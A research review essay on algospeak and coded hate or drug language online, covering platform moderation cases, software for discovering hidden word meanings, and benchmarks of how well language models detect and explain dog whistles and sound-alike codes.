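In *Beyond Algorithmic Detection*, Agarwal and Falade (2026) looked for toxic algospeak, which they define as coded language that conveys harm while evading detection. From 721,236 Reddit discussions about climate change, they took 13,780 posts that scored at least 0.60 on a measure of evasion, or about 1.9% if each discussion counts as one post. This share depends on the cutoff, and the score is a researcher's estimate of how evasive a post is, so it doesn't show what Reddit's filters did with the post.

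Agarwal and Falade mainly studied who notices the code. They found that general readers could detect a euphemistic label if they were alert to that kind of wording, but detecting misused scientific jargon took expertise. A code can therefore consist of respectable technical terms. They recommend user education for euphemisms and expert reviewers for jargon, since they don't expect one policy to work for both.

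VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025) describes a much smaller study in which two researchers hand-sorted comments under a single TikTok video. The video, which showed Elon Musk's controversial gesture at an event for President Trump's inauguration, had 70 million views and 131,000 comments by late January 2025. The researchers found neo-Nazi and white supremacist references in emojis, numbers and symbols. Some commenters explained to others how to use them.

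These coded comments were publicly visible, but the researchers also found open references to Adolf Hitler and Nazi Germany, mostly in German. The coded comments may therefore have survived because TikTok was removing few comments of either kind. Comparing the removal rates for the two would help settle this, but only TikTok has the data.

Any count based on text will also miss some coded language. *Algospeak as Register-Potential* (2026) describes TikTok users who combine writing, sound and images to avoid scrutiny, so a caption might seem innocent without the soundtrack.

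### What people do after a ban

Unlike most of this work, an older study of Instagram observed the effects of a real rule. In 2012, Instagram restricted hashtags popular in communities that present eating disorders as a reasonable way to live. It blocked some from search results, although people could still attach them to posts, and added health warnings to others. Stevie Chancellor, then a doctoral student at Georgia Tech, led the study, which examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 to see how these communities reacted. Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) summarises the results.

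People mostly stopped using the banned tags and switched to new spellings. The 17 restricted terms had an average of 40 variants each, about 680 in total, and one term had 107. Searches for the banned originals returned nothing, but searches for the variants worked. The new spellings defeated this filter, which was about as simple as a filter can be.

Posts with the new tags received 15% to 30% more likes and comments than posts with the original tags. They also mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the larger community. Georgia Tech presents this as a sign that the ban made things worse, and part of the mechanism is plausible. Before the ban, a search returned only the tag the person had typed. Afterwards, it could return dozens of similar tags, each leading to more posts.

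But the comparison is between tags, and different people may have used the old and new ones. Somebody with a passing interest might type the old tag, find nothing and leave, while the most committed members learned the new spellings. Average engagement would then rise even if the ban hadn't made any individual more active. The ban might also have kept some newcomers away, a benefit that would be hard to detect in a study of people who kept posting.

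In a follow-up study of more than two million Instagram posts, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) found that unusual spellings in the same community became more frequent over time, even after people had found workable substitutes. They treat distinctive spelling partly as a way for members to show solidarity and set themselves apart from outsiders. If so, members would keep changing some spellings even without a filter, because a spelling that everybody knows no longer sets them apart.

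Each entry on a moderator's list can therefore lead to dozens of new candidates. Software that looks for near matches could catch many of them, because the variants resembled the originals. It would miss people who switched to an unrelated ordinary word, and a study that looked for similar spellings would have missed them too. Chancellor suggested leaving the tags searchable and adding links on the results page to organisations that offer help, which would remove much of the reason to change the spelling.

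### Two posts with a monkey emoji

The Oversight Board hears appeals against Meta's decisions on Facebook and Instagram and can overrule them. Its work occasionally makes public how Meta's moderation operates internally. On 10 February 2026 it published *Emojis Targeting Black People*, a decision on two posts from May 2025 that Meta had left online.

A Facebook user in Brazil posted a scene from the comedy *The Hangover* in which two characters argue over who owns a monkey. Text on the video labelled the men "Barcelona" and "Real Madrid" and referred to boys rising to prominence in Brazilian football. The caption was a single monkey emoji. According to the Board, the post had more than 22,000 views, and 12 people reported it.

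The other post was a comment on an Instagram video from Ireland. The person in the video condemned a group of teenagers who had shouted a racist slur at a Black woman in the street. The commenter disagreed, hoped the situation would "blow up", and looked forward to having "glorious fun" in the street with a group represented by monkey emojis. Sixty-two people reported the comment.

The Brazilian post has a strong cover meaning because the clip does contain a monkey. To understand who the post refers to, a reader has to connect the clubs and the boys in the overlaid text with the monkey, and it helps to know that football fans have repeatedly abused Black players by comparing them to monkeys. The Irish comment is easier to interpret because the video above it is about a Black woman, and it is implausible that someone would literally hope to meet monkeys on an Irish street.

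Meta's automated systems flagged both posts as possible violations of its hateful conduct rules but acted on neither. A classifier judged the Brazilian post acceptable. It took no action on the Irish comment because it couldn't confidently determine that the comment was in English, a failure that may have had little to do with the emoji's meaning.

When users reported the posts, Meta didn't prioritize the posts for human review, and they stayed up. The users appealed, and human reviewers upheld the original decision in both cases. Meta later found that a fault in its tools had sent the Brazilian post for initial assessment to a reviewer who didn't know Portuguese. It attributed the other mistakes to ambiguous context, incomplete review and misapplied guidance. Meta's specialists looked again only after the Board selected the cases, and the company removed both posts in July 2025.

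Meta's reviewers misjudged the posts even though they had internal guidance that already listed the monkey emoji as a possible way of comparing people to animals. Meta's public rules also give the comparison of Black people to apes as an example of prohibited content.

Simply banning the emoji would have been a poor remedy. The Board examined the 150 public posts with the emoji that drew the most engagement over a year, and found that it mostly accompanied videos of monkeys, memes and pranks. Even in discussions of Black people, some writers used it to comment on racism they had encountered, and others, who were apparently Black, used it to joke about themselves. In posts about football, though, it was often abusive. As with "ice", where a symbol appears affects how likely it is to have its coded meaning.

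The Board also cites a study of messages sent to professional footballers in 2020, conducted by the players' trade union in England and Wales and the data company Signify. It found more than 3,000 explicitly abusive tweets, of which 56% were racist, and 29% of the racist ones used emojis. A filter for written slurs could therefore have missed roughly 500 of these tweets, although the study doesn't show how many of them any filter examined.

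Meta's policy choices made misses like these more likely. The company told the Board that its classifiers prioritise explicit violations to limit wrongful removals. Since January 2025 it has also generally waited for a report from a user or a trusted organisation before removing hateful conduct, instead of relying on automated detection alone. It now uses language models, but mainly to recheck content that another system has flagged for removal. This can prevent wrongful removals, but it can't catch harmful posts that the first system missed. No language model reviewed either of these two posts.

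The Board ruled that both posts broke Meta's rules and made three recommendations:

- Meta should audit the training data for its hateful-conduct systems and regularly add new examples of abusive emojis in all languages.
- It should coordinate its existing measures against hateful campaigns, including those that target people without naming them.
- It should actively monitor emoji abuse before, during and just after major sporting events such as the 2026 World Cup.

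The Board also repeated an earlier recommendation that Meta give users a chance to reconsider and correct a post themselves.

Meta must carry out the Board's rulings on individual posts, but it only has to respond to recommendations. It responded in an April 2026 update to its web page *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025). Meta marked the first and third recommendations as "implementing in full" and the second as work it already does, with no further updates planned. It promised to monitor emoji abuse around the World Cup and report back to the Board. It also announced that more advanced AI would work alongside its classifiers and human reviewers, and said it expects this AI to adapt better to changing code words and emoji meanings.

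"In full" overstates Meta's response on training data. The Board had said it would consider the recommendation implemented once it received detailed results of a first audit and a list of the resulting improvements. Meta replied that it generally updates the data every day, partly from user reports, and would consider how to share "relevant insights" in a confidential update. Daily updates don't guarantee better data, because the classifiers learn from human reviewers' decisions, which can be wrong. If the reviewers' original decisions on these two posts had gone into the training data, the classifier would have learned to treat both as harmless.

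## How can software discover that a word has a hidden meaning?

Someone at Meta already knew what the monkey emoji could mean, because the company's guidance listed it. But when a code is new, moderators may not know about it, and no list will contain it. Researchers have therefore built software that searches large collections of posts for words with hidden meanings, mostly by looking at the words around each word.

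Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Reading Thieves’ Cant*, give the example of "popcorn", which some people on Silk Road, a former online drug market, used as a word for marijuana. Words such as "eat" and "chocolate" tend to appear nearby when people mean the snack, while "buds" is more likely when they mean the drug. Software can detect this difference without any information about popcorn itself.

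### One vector for every meaning

To compare words by their neighbours, a computer needs to turn them into numbers. Word2Vec, for years the standard method, trains a small neural network to predict the words that appear near a given word. Each word ends up with a vector, a list of perhaps 200 numbers, and words with similar neighbours get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

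cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of the numbers in the same positions in u and v, and |u| and |v| are the lengths of the vectors. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Word2Vec produces static embeddings, an older kind that gives each word a single vector, so the frozen-water sense of "ice" outweighs the drug sense. In a simplified example, each vector has two numbers, one for neighbouring words to do with water and one for neighbouring words to do with drugs. A use of "ice" for frozen water is (1, 0), and a use for methamphetamine is (0, 1). A static embedding behaves roughly like the average of all the uses. On the general platform described earlier, where one use in 1,000 is coded, the average is (0.999, 0.001), and its similarity to a word used only for drugs is 0.001. A search for words that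 resemble "heroin" would not find it. The similarity is still only 0.11 if a tenth of the uses are coded, but it reaches 0.71 if half are.

Static embeddings do work for slang with only one meaning, such as "ammo", an example from Zhu and colleagues. Models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, produce contextual embeddings, which keep the two senses apart. But a common word may then have thousands of vectors, one for each use, so there is no longer a single list of the words most similar to "heroin". Software that relied on such a list had to be redesigned.

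### Two vectors for "popcorn"

Yuan and colleagues kept static embeddings but gave each word two vectors, one learned from an underground forum and one from ordinary text. Their system, CantReader, learns both by training a single network on the two collections, with a separate input for each and a shared output. Vectors from separate Word2Vec runs aren't comparable, because each run starts from random numbers. When the researchers trained Word2Vec twice on the same Wikipedia text, the average similarity between a word's two vectors was only 0.49. When they gave CantReader the same text for both collections, the average was 0.98.

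CantReader uses three collections: posts from an underground forum, posts from Reddit, and English Wikipedia. It flags a word if the words around it on the forum are unlike those around it on Reddit, provided that its use on Reddit is roughly similar to its use in Wikipedia. The comparison with Wikipedia removes words that are unusual only on Reddit. "Damage", for example, often came up on Reddit in discussions of computer games, so it looked suspicious on the Silk Road forum, where it had its dictionary meaning. The similarity for "popcorn" was 0.256 between Silk Road and Reddit, and 0.474 between Reddit and Wikipedia. The first figure is too high for the word to be flagged under any cut-off that Yuan and colleagues list for Silk Road and Reddit, so the example may come from a run with other settings. Another component then looks for a category that the flagged word might belong to, and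 gave a 93% probability that "popcorn" meant marijuana.

The researchers ran CantReader on 375,993 threads from four underground forums, and it reported 3,462 words as jargon. It found 598 of the 774 terms they already knew to be jargon, a recall of 77%. They checked a random 200 of the other reported words by hand and confirmed that 182 were jargon, a precision of 91%.

About 900 of the reported words were abbreviations, acronyms or deliberate misspellings, which mostly have a weaker cover meaning than "popcorn". The length of the list also depends on the cut-off. Yuan and colleagues set it so that an ordinary word would have a 5% chance of falling below it, and in a large vocabulary many ordinary words would.

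Zhu and colleagues later ran CantReader on Reddit posts about drugs and couldn't reproduce its results, even after contacting its creators. None of its top 20 candidates was on the test's list of drug euphemisms. The test may have been unfair, since CantReader looks for jargon of any kind and more than two fifths of the posts came from a Bitcoin forum, yet any Bitcoin jargon it found would have counted as a mistake.

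### Filling in the blank

Zhu and colleagues developed a method that starts with plain words instead of disguised ones. A moderator supplies a collection of posts and a list of target words, such as "heroin" and "cocaine". The software finds sentences that contain those words and uses BERT, a language model trained to fill in blanks, to work out which other words could fit in their place. The researchers first trained BERT further on the posts to adapt it to the forum's vocabulary.

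Take an invented sentence: "The seller hid two grams of heroin in a birthday card."

1. The software replaces the target word with a blank, which leaves "The seller hid two grams of ___ in a birthday card."
2. BERT gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the blank. Suppose the top five are "cocaine" (0.20), "coke" (0.12), "heroin" (0.10), "ice" (0.06) and "glitter" (0.05).
3. At least one target word is in the top five, so the software keeps the sentence as informative. It would discard a question about why heroin is so hard to find, if BERT's top suggestions were words like "jobs" and "him".
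4. The software adds up each word's probabilities across all the sentences that it kept, and ranks the words by their totals.

In symbols, the score of a candidate word c is:

score(c) = Σ P(c | m)

The sum runs over every informative sentence m, and P(c | m) is the probability that c fills the blank in m. If "ice" has a probability of 0.09 and "glitter" 0.01 in another informative sentence, their scores become 0.15 and 0.06. Summing therefore ranks words that fit many sentences above a word that fits only one odd sentence.

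The ranking step scores "ice" using sentences about heroin, without using any post that contains "ice". The method therefore depends on BERT having learned during training that "ice" fits in those sentences.

### What a list of 20 words is worth

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on three collections of posts. They scored the results against a list of drug slang from the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) and online slang dictionaries for weapons and sexuality.

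| Topic | Posts | Correct in the top 20 | Correct in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 1,271,907 | 45% | 36% |
| Weapons | 310,898 | 45% | 20% |
| Sexuality | 2,894,869 | 40% | 19% |

The best of the earlier systems scored 30% in the top 20 for drugs and weapons, and 25% for sexuality. Discarding uninformative sentences considerably improved the score for drugs, where the same method without that step also scored 30%. The step made no difference to the top 20 for sexuality.

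A moderator who reads the top 20 candidates for weapons would find nine euphemisms and 11 false leads, which is well worth a few minutes' work. The next 80 candidates contain only 11 more euphemisms, or about one in seven. For drugs, the next 80 contain 27, so it would be worth reading further.

The scores are probably somewhat too low, because the reference lists are incomplete. The researchers checked ten of the drug terms counted as mistakes and judged only five to be wrong. Some of the others were drug slang that the DEA had missed. The researchers couldn't measure recall, because a word on the DEA's list, such as "chicken", might not appear in the posts at all, or might appear only in its ordinary sense. So the scores don't show how many euphemisms a moderator would still be missing after reading all 100 candidates.

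Even after software discovers that "ice" can mean a drug, moderators still have to work out which of the 10 million posts containing the word are about drugs. Zhu and colleagues did not test the system with professional moderators, so its effect on their workload is unknown.

### From "ice" to methamphetamine

The other algorithm works out what a euphemism stands for. It learns from sentences with known answers, which the software creates without human labelling by again deleting target words. If it deletes "cocaine" from a sentence, the right answer for the blank is "cocaine". This is what "self-supervised" means in the paper's title.

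The algorithm uses two classifiers in turn. To work out which drug "ice" refers to, it collects every sentence that contains the word and replaces the word with a blank. A coarse classifier then filters out sentences that aren't about drugs. It would probably keep "The ___ from the new seller isn't as pure as he promised" and reject "I slipped on the ___ outside the library." A fine-grained classifier assigns each remaining sentence to one of 33 drugs, and the algorithm counts the results. If 600 sentences remain and the classifier assigns 280 to methamphetamine and 190 to cocaine, the output is 47% methamphetamine, 32% cocaine, and small shares for the other drugs.

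Counting across sentences matters because the fine-grained classifier is weak. In tests it named the right drug for only 24% of individual sentences, compared with 3% for random guessing. Even with all the sentences combined, the algorithm ranked the correct drug first for 20% of euphemisms and in the top three for 38%. It did better where there were fewer options, ranking the right answer in the top three for 67% of weapon terms (out of nine possible answers) and 64% of sexual terms (out of 12). Without the coarse classifier, its first choice for drug terms was right 11% of the time.

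The coarse classifier was 90.1% accurate on a test set in which half of the sentences were relevant. If it were equally accurate on relevant and irrelevant sentences from the general platform, it would keep about 9,000 sentences about methamphetamine and about 990,000 about frozen water. The fine-grained classifier would assign a drug to every one, so the result would mostly be noise. The method is much better suited to a forum where people often talk about drugs.

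The software also works better on some subjects than others. In preliminary experiments with hate speech, it produced many false matches for racial slurs. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is because "pot" always refers to one drug, while the people who wrote the hate speech posts used slurs loosely and interchangeably with ordinary swearwords.

*Towards Dark Jargon Interpretation in Underground Forums* (2020) maps each suspicious word to an ordinary one, representing words as probability distributions, which people can inspect more easily than vectors. *Keyword-Oriented Multimodal Modeling for Euphemism Identification* (2025) adds speech for all three topics, and images for drugs and weapons, to the text that Zhu and colleagues used. Its answers still come from the same list of 33 drugs, nine weapons and 12 sexual terms, so any other substance would be misidentified as one of those 33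 drugs.

### Nicknames for politicians

To get around censorship, users of Sina Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, invented many nicknames for politicians, such as "Peace West King" for the disgraced Bo Xilai. Researchers call these nicknames "morphs", and they call the task of identifying who a morph refers to "morph resolution". According to You (2018), Huang and colleagues were the first to study this problem, in 2013.

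Huang and colleagues used timing. A politician in a scandal is in the news for a few weeks, and people use the politician's nickname most during those weeks. Their system gathered text from that period, including uncensored sources that used real names, and ranked the people mentioned by how closely they matched the nickname. According to You, the method needed a large amount of hand-annotated text. Later systems relied more on context, and some also analysed the nickname's characters and their components.

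A censor can use the same system that a researcher uses to find out who "Peace West King" is. The method of Zhu and colleagues can also be used for censorship, because the software processes target words the same way whatever their subject. A moderator can enter the names of drugs, and a government can enter the names of dissidents or the date of a massacre. Zhu and colleagues describe an earlier system that used results from Baidu, China's leading search engine, to infer whether a search term should be blocked. It covered subjects such as gambling, drugs and surrogacy, but its design would also work for political subjects.

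In *Making FETCH! Happen*, Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024) warn that software for finding coded language could expose words that protect activists or marginalised groups, and they recommend that people review its output. Review can catch mistakes, but it doesn't stop a censor from using the correct results.

### Looking for new dog whistles

To test whether software could find dog whistles that nobody had listed yet, Sasse and colleagues gave each system 20% of a list of known ones as seeds and checked how many of the other 80% it found. The systems searched three collections: 16,000 Reddit posts that all contained a dog whistle, about 300,000 posts from the far-right platform Gab, and 7 million tweets. The researchers scored the results with F0.5, a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision, because a person has to read every false lead.

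The older methods almost completely failed. On a scale from 0 to 100, Word2Vec scored 5.9 on Reddit, 1.9 on Gab and 2.5 on Twitter. Zhu and colleagues' blank-filling method scored no more than about 1 on any platform, partly because BERT-style models fill a blank with a single word or word fragment, while many dog whistles are phrases.

The researchers' own system, EarShot, converts whole posts into vectors and finds the posts closest in meaning to those that contain a seed. In one version, a language model then lists any dog whistles in these posts. In the other version, a classifier keeps only the posts that seem hateful or coded, and a simpler program extracts their keywords. EarShot's best scores were 23.3 on Reddit, 5.7 on Gab and 4.6 on Twitter.

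EarShot's results on Twitter show how hard it is to find most dog whistles without also making many false suggestions. With one small language model, it found 60% of the hidden dog whistles, but fewer than 1% of its suggestions were correct, so a reviewer would have to read more than 100 suggestions for each real one. With keyword extraction, 10% of its suggestions were correct, but it found only 1.5% of the dog whistles. The test was also easier than real moderation, because the researchers had built the dataset so that one tweet in seven contained a known dog whistle.

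EarShot tended to find old, famous expressions and to miss the ones moderators most need help with: recent expressions, phrases with many innocent uses, and emojis. Some of its successes may also be partly due to memorization, since the language models could have seen the list of dog whistles in their training data.

### What has replaced these systems

The language models in EarShot were small even for 2024. Much larger ones have since overtaken the older methods at deciding whether a post contains coded language. In a test by Firoozfar and colleagues on 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts, a Word2Vec system that compared posts with known coded terms classified 51.5% correctly. Always answering "no" would have been correct for 55.2%, the share of posts without coded language. GPT-5.4 classified 78.5% correctly without a taxonomy in its prompt and 84.3% with the researchers' own.

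Language models can also notice a coded word that they have never seen used that way. In *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) took 80 tweets about opioids and 80 on other subjects, all containing ambiguous slang terms, and replaced each term with the name of a Pokémon. On average, four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, detected 59% of the opioid tweets, and 98% of the tweets they flagged were about opioids. One slang dictionary detected 10% of the opioid tweets and another detected none.

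The precision would be far lower on a real platform. If one post in 1,000 were about opioids, the same error rates would produce more than 15 false alarms for each correctly flagged post. A recall of 59% is still useful, because discovering a word doesn't require catching every post that contains it. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a few examples may be enough for researchers to recognise a new term and search for it. If a model had an independent 59% chance of catching each post, it would miss a term that appeared in three posts only about 7% of the time.

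Cost is a bigger obstacle. Carpenter and colleagues note that running a commercial model on enough posts can be prohibitively expensive, so researchers often use a slang dictionary to choose which posts to give it. But a post whose code word is too new to be in the dictionary may never reach the model, which could have recognised the word.

The older methods depend on existing knowledge in other ways. Zhu and colleagues' method needs target words, and Sasse and colleagues' method needs seeds. CantReader needs neither, but somebody has to find an underground forum for it first, and it ignores any word that appears in fewer than 20 different contexts there or on Reddit. All of them rely on people writing fairly freely around the code word. Zhu and colleagues point out that the people whose posts they studied may not have been hiding anything, since "pot" is the normal word for marijuana on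 a drug forum. They expect their method to resist evasion reasonably well, because changing the surrounding words might confuse the intended readers too. That seems right for a large forum, but if two people agree on a code name for a single plan and use it once, in a sentence that doesn't hint at its meaning, these methods have almost nothing to learn from.

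## How well do large language models decode coded language?

Software such as CantReader learns from many uses of a word, so it needs a large collection of posts. With a large language model, an operator can also paste in a single post and ask whether it contains coded language. Answering that question involves three tasks, and models do much better at some than at others.

When a candidate promises to protect "the old families of the valley", a model might notice that the speech has a hidden message, locate the phrase that carries it, and explain that the candidate is promising to keep newcomers out. It might also notice the message but attribute it to the word "protect", or locate the right phrase but explain it as nostalgia. Noticing a hidden message is enough to send a post to a human reviewer. Locating the phrase gives the reviewer something to search for, and explaining it lets someone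 decide whether the post breaks a rule.

### Early tests on dog whistles

In *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) compiled a glossary of 340 English dog whistles, mostly from American politics, and asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to explain them. One entry is "cosmopolitan", which most people take to mean worldly but some antisemites use to mean Jewish.

GPT-3's performance depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Its answers contained the hidden meaning 8.5% of the time when the prompt neither defined a dog whistle nor hinted at a secret, and 54.3% of the time when the prompt included a definition and the word "secretly". Across all 12 versions of the prompt, GPT-3 gave the hidden meaning at least once for 80.3% of the dog whistles. Some of these answers may have been guesses, since many of the dog whistles target the same few groups. Still, GPT-3 seems to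 have learned far more of the meanings than it gave when the prompt didn't mention a secret.

Mendelsohn and colleagues also tested Perspective API, a Google tool that scores text for toxicity. They took 237 hateful sentences with a gap for a group's name and filled it with an ordinary name, a slur or a dog whistle. The sentences were hateful in every version, but Perspective gave them lower scores with a dog whistle than with the ordinary name. On average it also scored sentences with slurs lower than those with ordinary names, so the tool may have had trouble with unfamiliar names for groups in general, coded or not.

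In a small trial, the researchers gave GPT-4 real messages and asked it to identify the dog whistle in each. One contained "did you see Kyle?", in which the last two words sound like the Nazi slogan "Sieg Heil". GPT-4 missed the phrase and made up a false explanation, but it still concluded that the message was covertly white supremacist, so anyone who checked only the verdict would have counted this as a success.

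Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, scored the three tasks separately. They gave four language models and 62 crowd workers 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle. These are some of the F1 scores, out of 100:

| Task | Crowd workers | GPT-4, no examples in the prompt | Gemini, examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 64.8 | 85.7 | 88.3 |
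| Locating | 33.6 | 48.0 | 76.0 |
| Explaining | 29.7 | 37.1 | 73.5 |

A model that doesn't notice a dog whistle can't locate or explain it, so scores were bound to fall from one task to the next. GPT-4's score fell far more than this would explain. The models often noticed that a sentence contained a dog whistle and then picked out a different phrase that was provocative but not coded.

The crowd workers did worse than the models, even though the workers could choose terms and definitions from a list. The workers were members of the general public, so this result doesn't show how the models compare with people who know the codes.

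GPT-4 did much better when people had already found the coded term and explained it. Kruk and colleagues gave it a dog whistle, the hidden meaning and about ten sentences containing the term, and asked which sentences used the hidden meaning. They asked each question three times and kept only the answers that were the same every time. On a small hand-labelled test set, 95.7% of the uses that GPT-4 identified as coded were in fact coded.

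The researchers then ran this procedure on 100,000 Reddit comments and excerpts from congressional speeches, all containing a known dog whistle, and collected 16,550 coded examples. They checked 400 of these by hand and found a precision of 85.3%. Coded uses were rarer in the 100,000 texts than in the test set, which may have lowered precision.

Some of GPT-4's mistakes involved dog whistles with a different hidden meaning from the one in the glossary. In most of the others, the speaker invoked the coded meaning without intending to attack anybody. In 2001, for example, Representative Cynthia McKinney told the House that Muslims abroad feared a war against Islam. Kruk and colleagues interpret her use of "terrorist" as a reference to the prejudice she was criticising, but GPT-4 put her speech in the same category as speeches that expressed that prejudice.

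### What ten example posts can do

The vocabulary of a closed community has usually had much less press coverage than dog whistles from mainstream politics. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) tested models on such vocabulary, using 19.4 million posts they collected from two extremist forums, the white supremacist Stormfront and the misogynist Incels. Software selected 3,050 words from each forum that its members seemed to use distinctively. An expert on each forum then decided which were in-group terms, and seven language models tried to make the same decisions.

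Meta's Llama 3.3 did best, with an F1 of 80.0% for Incels and 64.4% for Stormfront. The higher Incels score may partly reflect how many more of its words the experts had accepted, 1,401 compared with 399 for Stormfront. A model that accepted every word would have an F1 of about 63% for Incels and 23% for Stormfront, so Llama improved on that baseline by more for Stormfront.

Incels members also build many of their words from the same few parts, and 570 of the accepted words contain at least one of seven. A model can recognise these words by their parts without knowing what the words mean. When de Kock and colleagues left them out, the best score for Incels fell to 71.0%.

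Llama 3.3 then wrote definitions of words that experts had already confirmed as in-group terms. Given only the word and a general description of the task, it defined 44.7% of the Incels terms correctly. It defined 90.3% correctly when the prompt also named the forum, described its ideology and included ten posts containing the word. For Stormfront, the best result was 73.5%, and including ten posts was hardly better than including one. De Kock and colleagues suggest that this is because Stormfront members rely more on acronyms and symbols. Ten posts can show a reader that an acronym is a friendly way to sign off without showing what the letters stand for.

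This seems to conflict with the Discord study by Okatsu and colleagues, in which 40 neighbouring messages hardly helped the students. But those messages surrounded a single use of a term and might never repeat it, whereas the ten Incels posts all contained the word. A moderator can collect such posts with a simple search if people have used the word often enough and somebody has already spotted it.

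Example posts can also mislead a model. "Apache" was an in-group term because of a transphobic meme, but all ten posts the model received with the term were about actual helicopters.

The 90.3% figure therefore applies only to explaining words, and only to words from one forum. Many of these words weren't disguises. The experts also accepted names of people who matter to the community and slang that has spread beyond it. De Kock and colleagues think Incels members use their vocabulary more to show that they belong than to hide what they mean.

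### Eleven ways to encode a meaning

Firoozfar and colleagues test how well more recent models notice and locate coded language, and they cover more kinds of it. For the study, two trained annotators labelled 1,400 TikTok captions and 600 Bluesky posts by hand. They marked 1,737 coded expressions and assigned each to one or more of the 11 classes in the researchers' taxonomy.

The table below shows how GPT-5.4 did on each class when its prompt included the taxonomy. "Noticed" is the share of posts containing that kind of code that the model flagged, and "located" is the share of the coded expressions it picked out. The third column shows whether the code changes a word's form or gives an existing expression a different referent, a distinction the taxonomy doesn't make.

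| Class | What the writer does | What changes | Noticed | Located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthographic transformation | Alters the spelling | Form | 94.0% | 89.5% |
| Phonetic substitution | Uses something that sounds similar | Form, though the result may be another real word | 76.4% | 68.5% |
| Formal compression | Uses initials or a shortened word, such as "DV" for domestic violence | Form | 72.1% | 61.5% |
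| Formal encoding systems | Applies a reversible rule, such as a cipher | Form | 95.2% | 44.9% |
| Conventional sign reassignment | Gives an existing word or number a new agreed meaning | Referent | 71.1% | 56.7% |
| Morpho-lexical encoding | Builds a new word from old parts, such as "covidiot" | Form | 82.1% | 52.9% |
| Referential alias encoding | Uses another label for a specific person or organisation, such as "The Rock" for Dwayne Johnson | Referent | 100% | 90.6% |
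| Semantic circumlocution | Uses a softer or vaguer description, such as "passed away" | Wording, and the reader may have to infer the referent | 76.3% | 58.5% |
| Metaphor and metonymy | Uses something similar or associated, such as "snow" for cocaine | Referent | 93.3% | 68.0% |
| Pictorial and symbolic encoding | Uses emojis or other symbols | Either | 93.1% | 57.1% |
| Cross-linguistic transformation | Switches language or script, such as "muerte" for death | Form | 80.0% | 30.8% |

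GPT-5.4 was worst at noticing conventional sign reassignment, in which people agree to give a word a new meaning. It was much better at noticing metaphors and aliases, although these don't change a word's spelling either. A metaphor such as "snow" for cocaine relies on a resemblance, and many aliases are famous or describe the person, whereas an agreed meaning may have no connection with the word. However, the sample included only 45 posts with metaphors and 29 with aliases.

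The model flagged 95.2% of the posts that contained a cipher, probably because enciphered text looks strange, but it located fewer than half of the enciphered expressions.

Firoozfar and colleagues tested three models with and without the taxonomy:

| Model | Accuracy at noticing, without → with | Precision at locating, without → with | Recall at locating, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% → 84.3% | 79.1% → 70.7% | 48.3% → 62.3% |
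| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% → 83.2% | 74.6% → 72.0% | 61.8% → 66.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 79.8% → 82.8% | 68.3% → 71.3% | 53.4% → 58.9% |

The taxonomy helped GPT-5.4 most, largely because that model had missed so much without it. But it also raised the share of uncoded posts that GPT-5.4 flagged from 6.7% to 10.0%. Sonnet 4.6 gained only one percentage point in accuracy, and its share of false alarms rose from 9.4% to 14.4%.

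The researchers also tried four taxonomies from earlier studies, and two of them made GPT-5.4 less accurate than it was with no taxonomy. A list of things to look for can apparently make a model more likely to miss anything not on it. Even with the full taxonomy, GPT-5.4 located only 147 of the 257 expressions that combined two or more kinds of code, compared with 101 without a taxonomy.

The prompt also asked what each expression meant, but the researchers scored only whether the models noticed and located the expressions, so the study doesn't show how often the models explained them correctly.

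As of early December, there seem to be no preprints that test models released since mid-2026 on coded language. The newest models probably do better than these three, but it isn't clear by how much.

### When the code depends on sound

Some Chinese-speaking customers use sound-alikes to warn each other about restaurants on Google Maps. For example, "not tasty" is *bù hǎo chī*, which said quickly sounds like *bào chī* (roughly "newspaper eat"). The restaurant's owner may see only a baffling translation.

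*"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* reports how well five models detected coded language in these reviews. DeepSeek V3.2 had the highest F1, 0.78. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most coded reviews, 92%, but a third of the reviews it flagged were not coded. GPT-5-mini found 80%, and 31% of the reviews it flagged were not coded.

Firoozfar and colleagues later tested models on 800 of the same reviews. GPT-5.4 found only 17% of the coded reviews without the taxonomy and 42% with it, although the smaller GPT-5-mini had found 80% in the earlier study. The results probably differ because the two studies asked for different things. Firoozfar and colleagues told the models to count an expression only if it hid something sensitive or likely to attract moderation, while the review dataset counts any deliberate disguise. The dataset's most frequent coded expression, which appears 102 times, is just a cute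 way to write the Chinese word for "of", so a model that followed the stricter instructions should have ignored it.

The review study also tested understanding indirectly by asking models to predict how many stars each reviewer had given. GPT-5-mini's mean squared error fell from 0.68 to 0.55 when the researchers replaced the codes with their meanings, so the model had evidently missed useful information in the coded reviews. DeepSeek V3.2's error barely changed (from 0.80 to 0.82), which suggests that its errors had other causes.

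*Lost in Pronunciation* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test, using 500 posts from the Chinese platform RedNote, half of them offensive. Every post, including the harmless ones, contained a sound-alike substitution, so a model had to understand the post well enough to recognise an insult rather than merely notice the substitution. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, had an F1 score of 0.672. Of the posts it flagged, 87.7% were offensive, but it found only 54.4% of the offensive posts.

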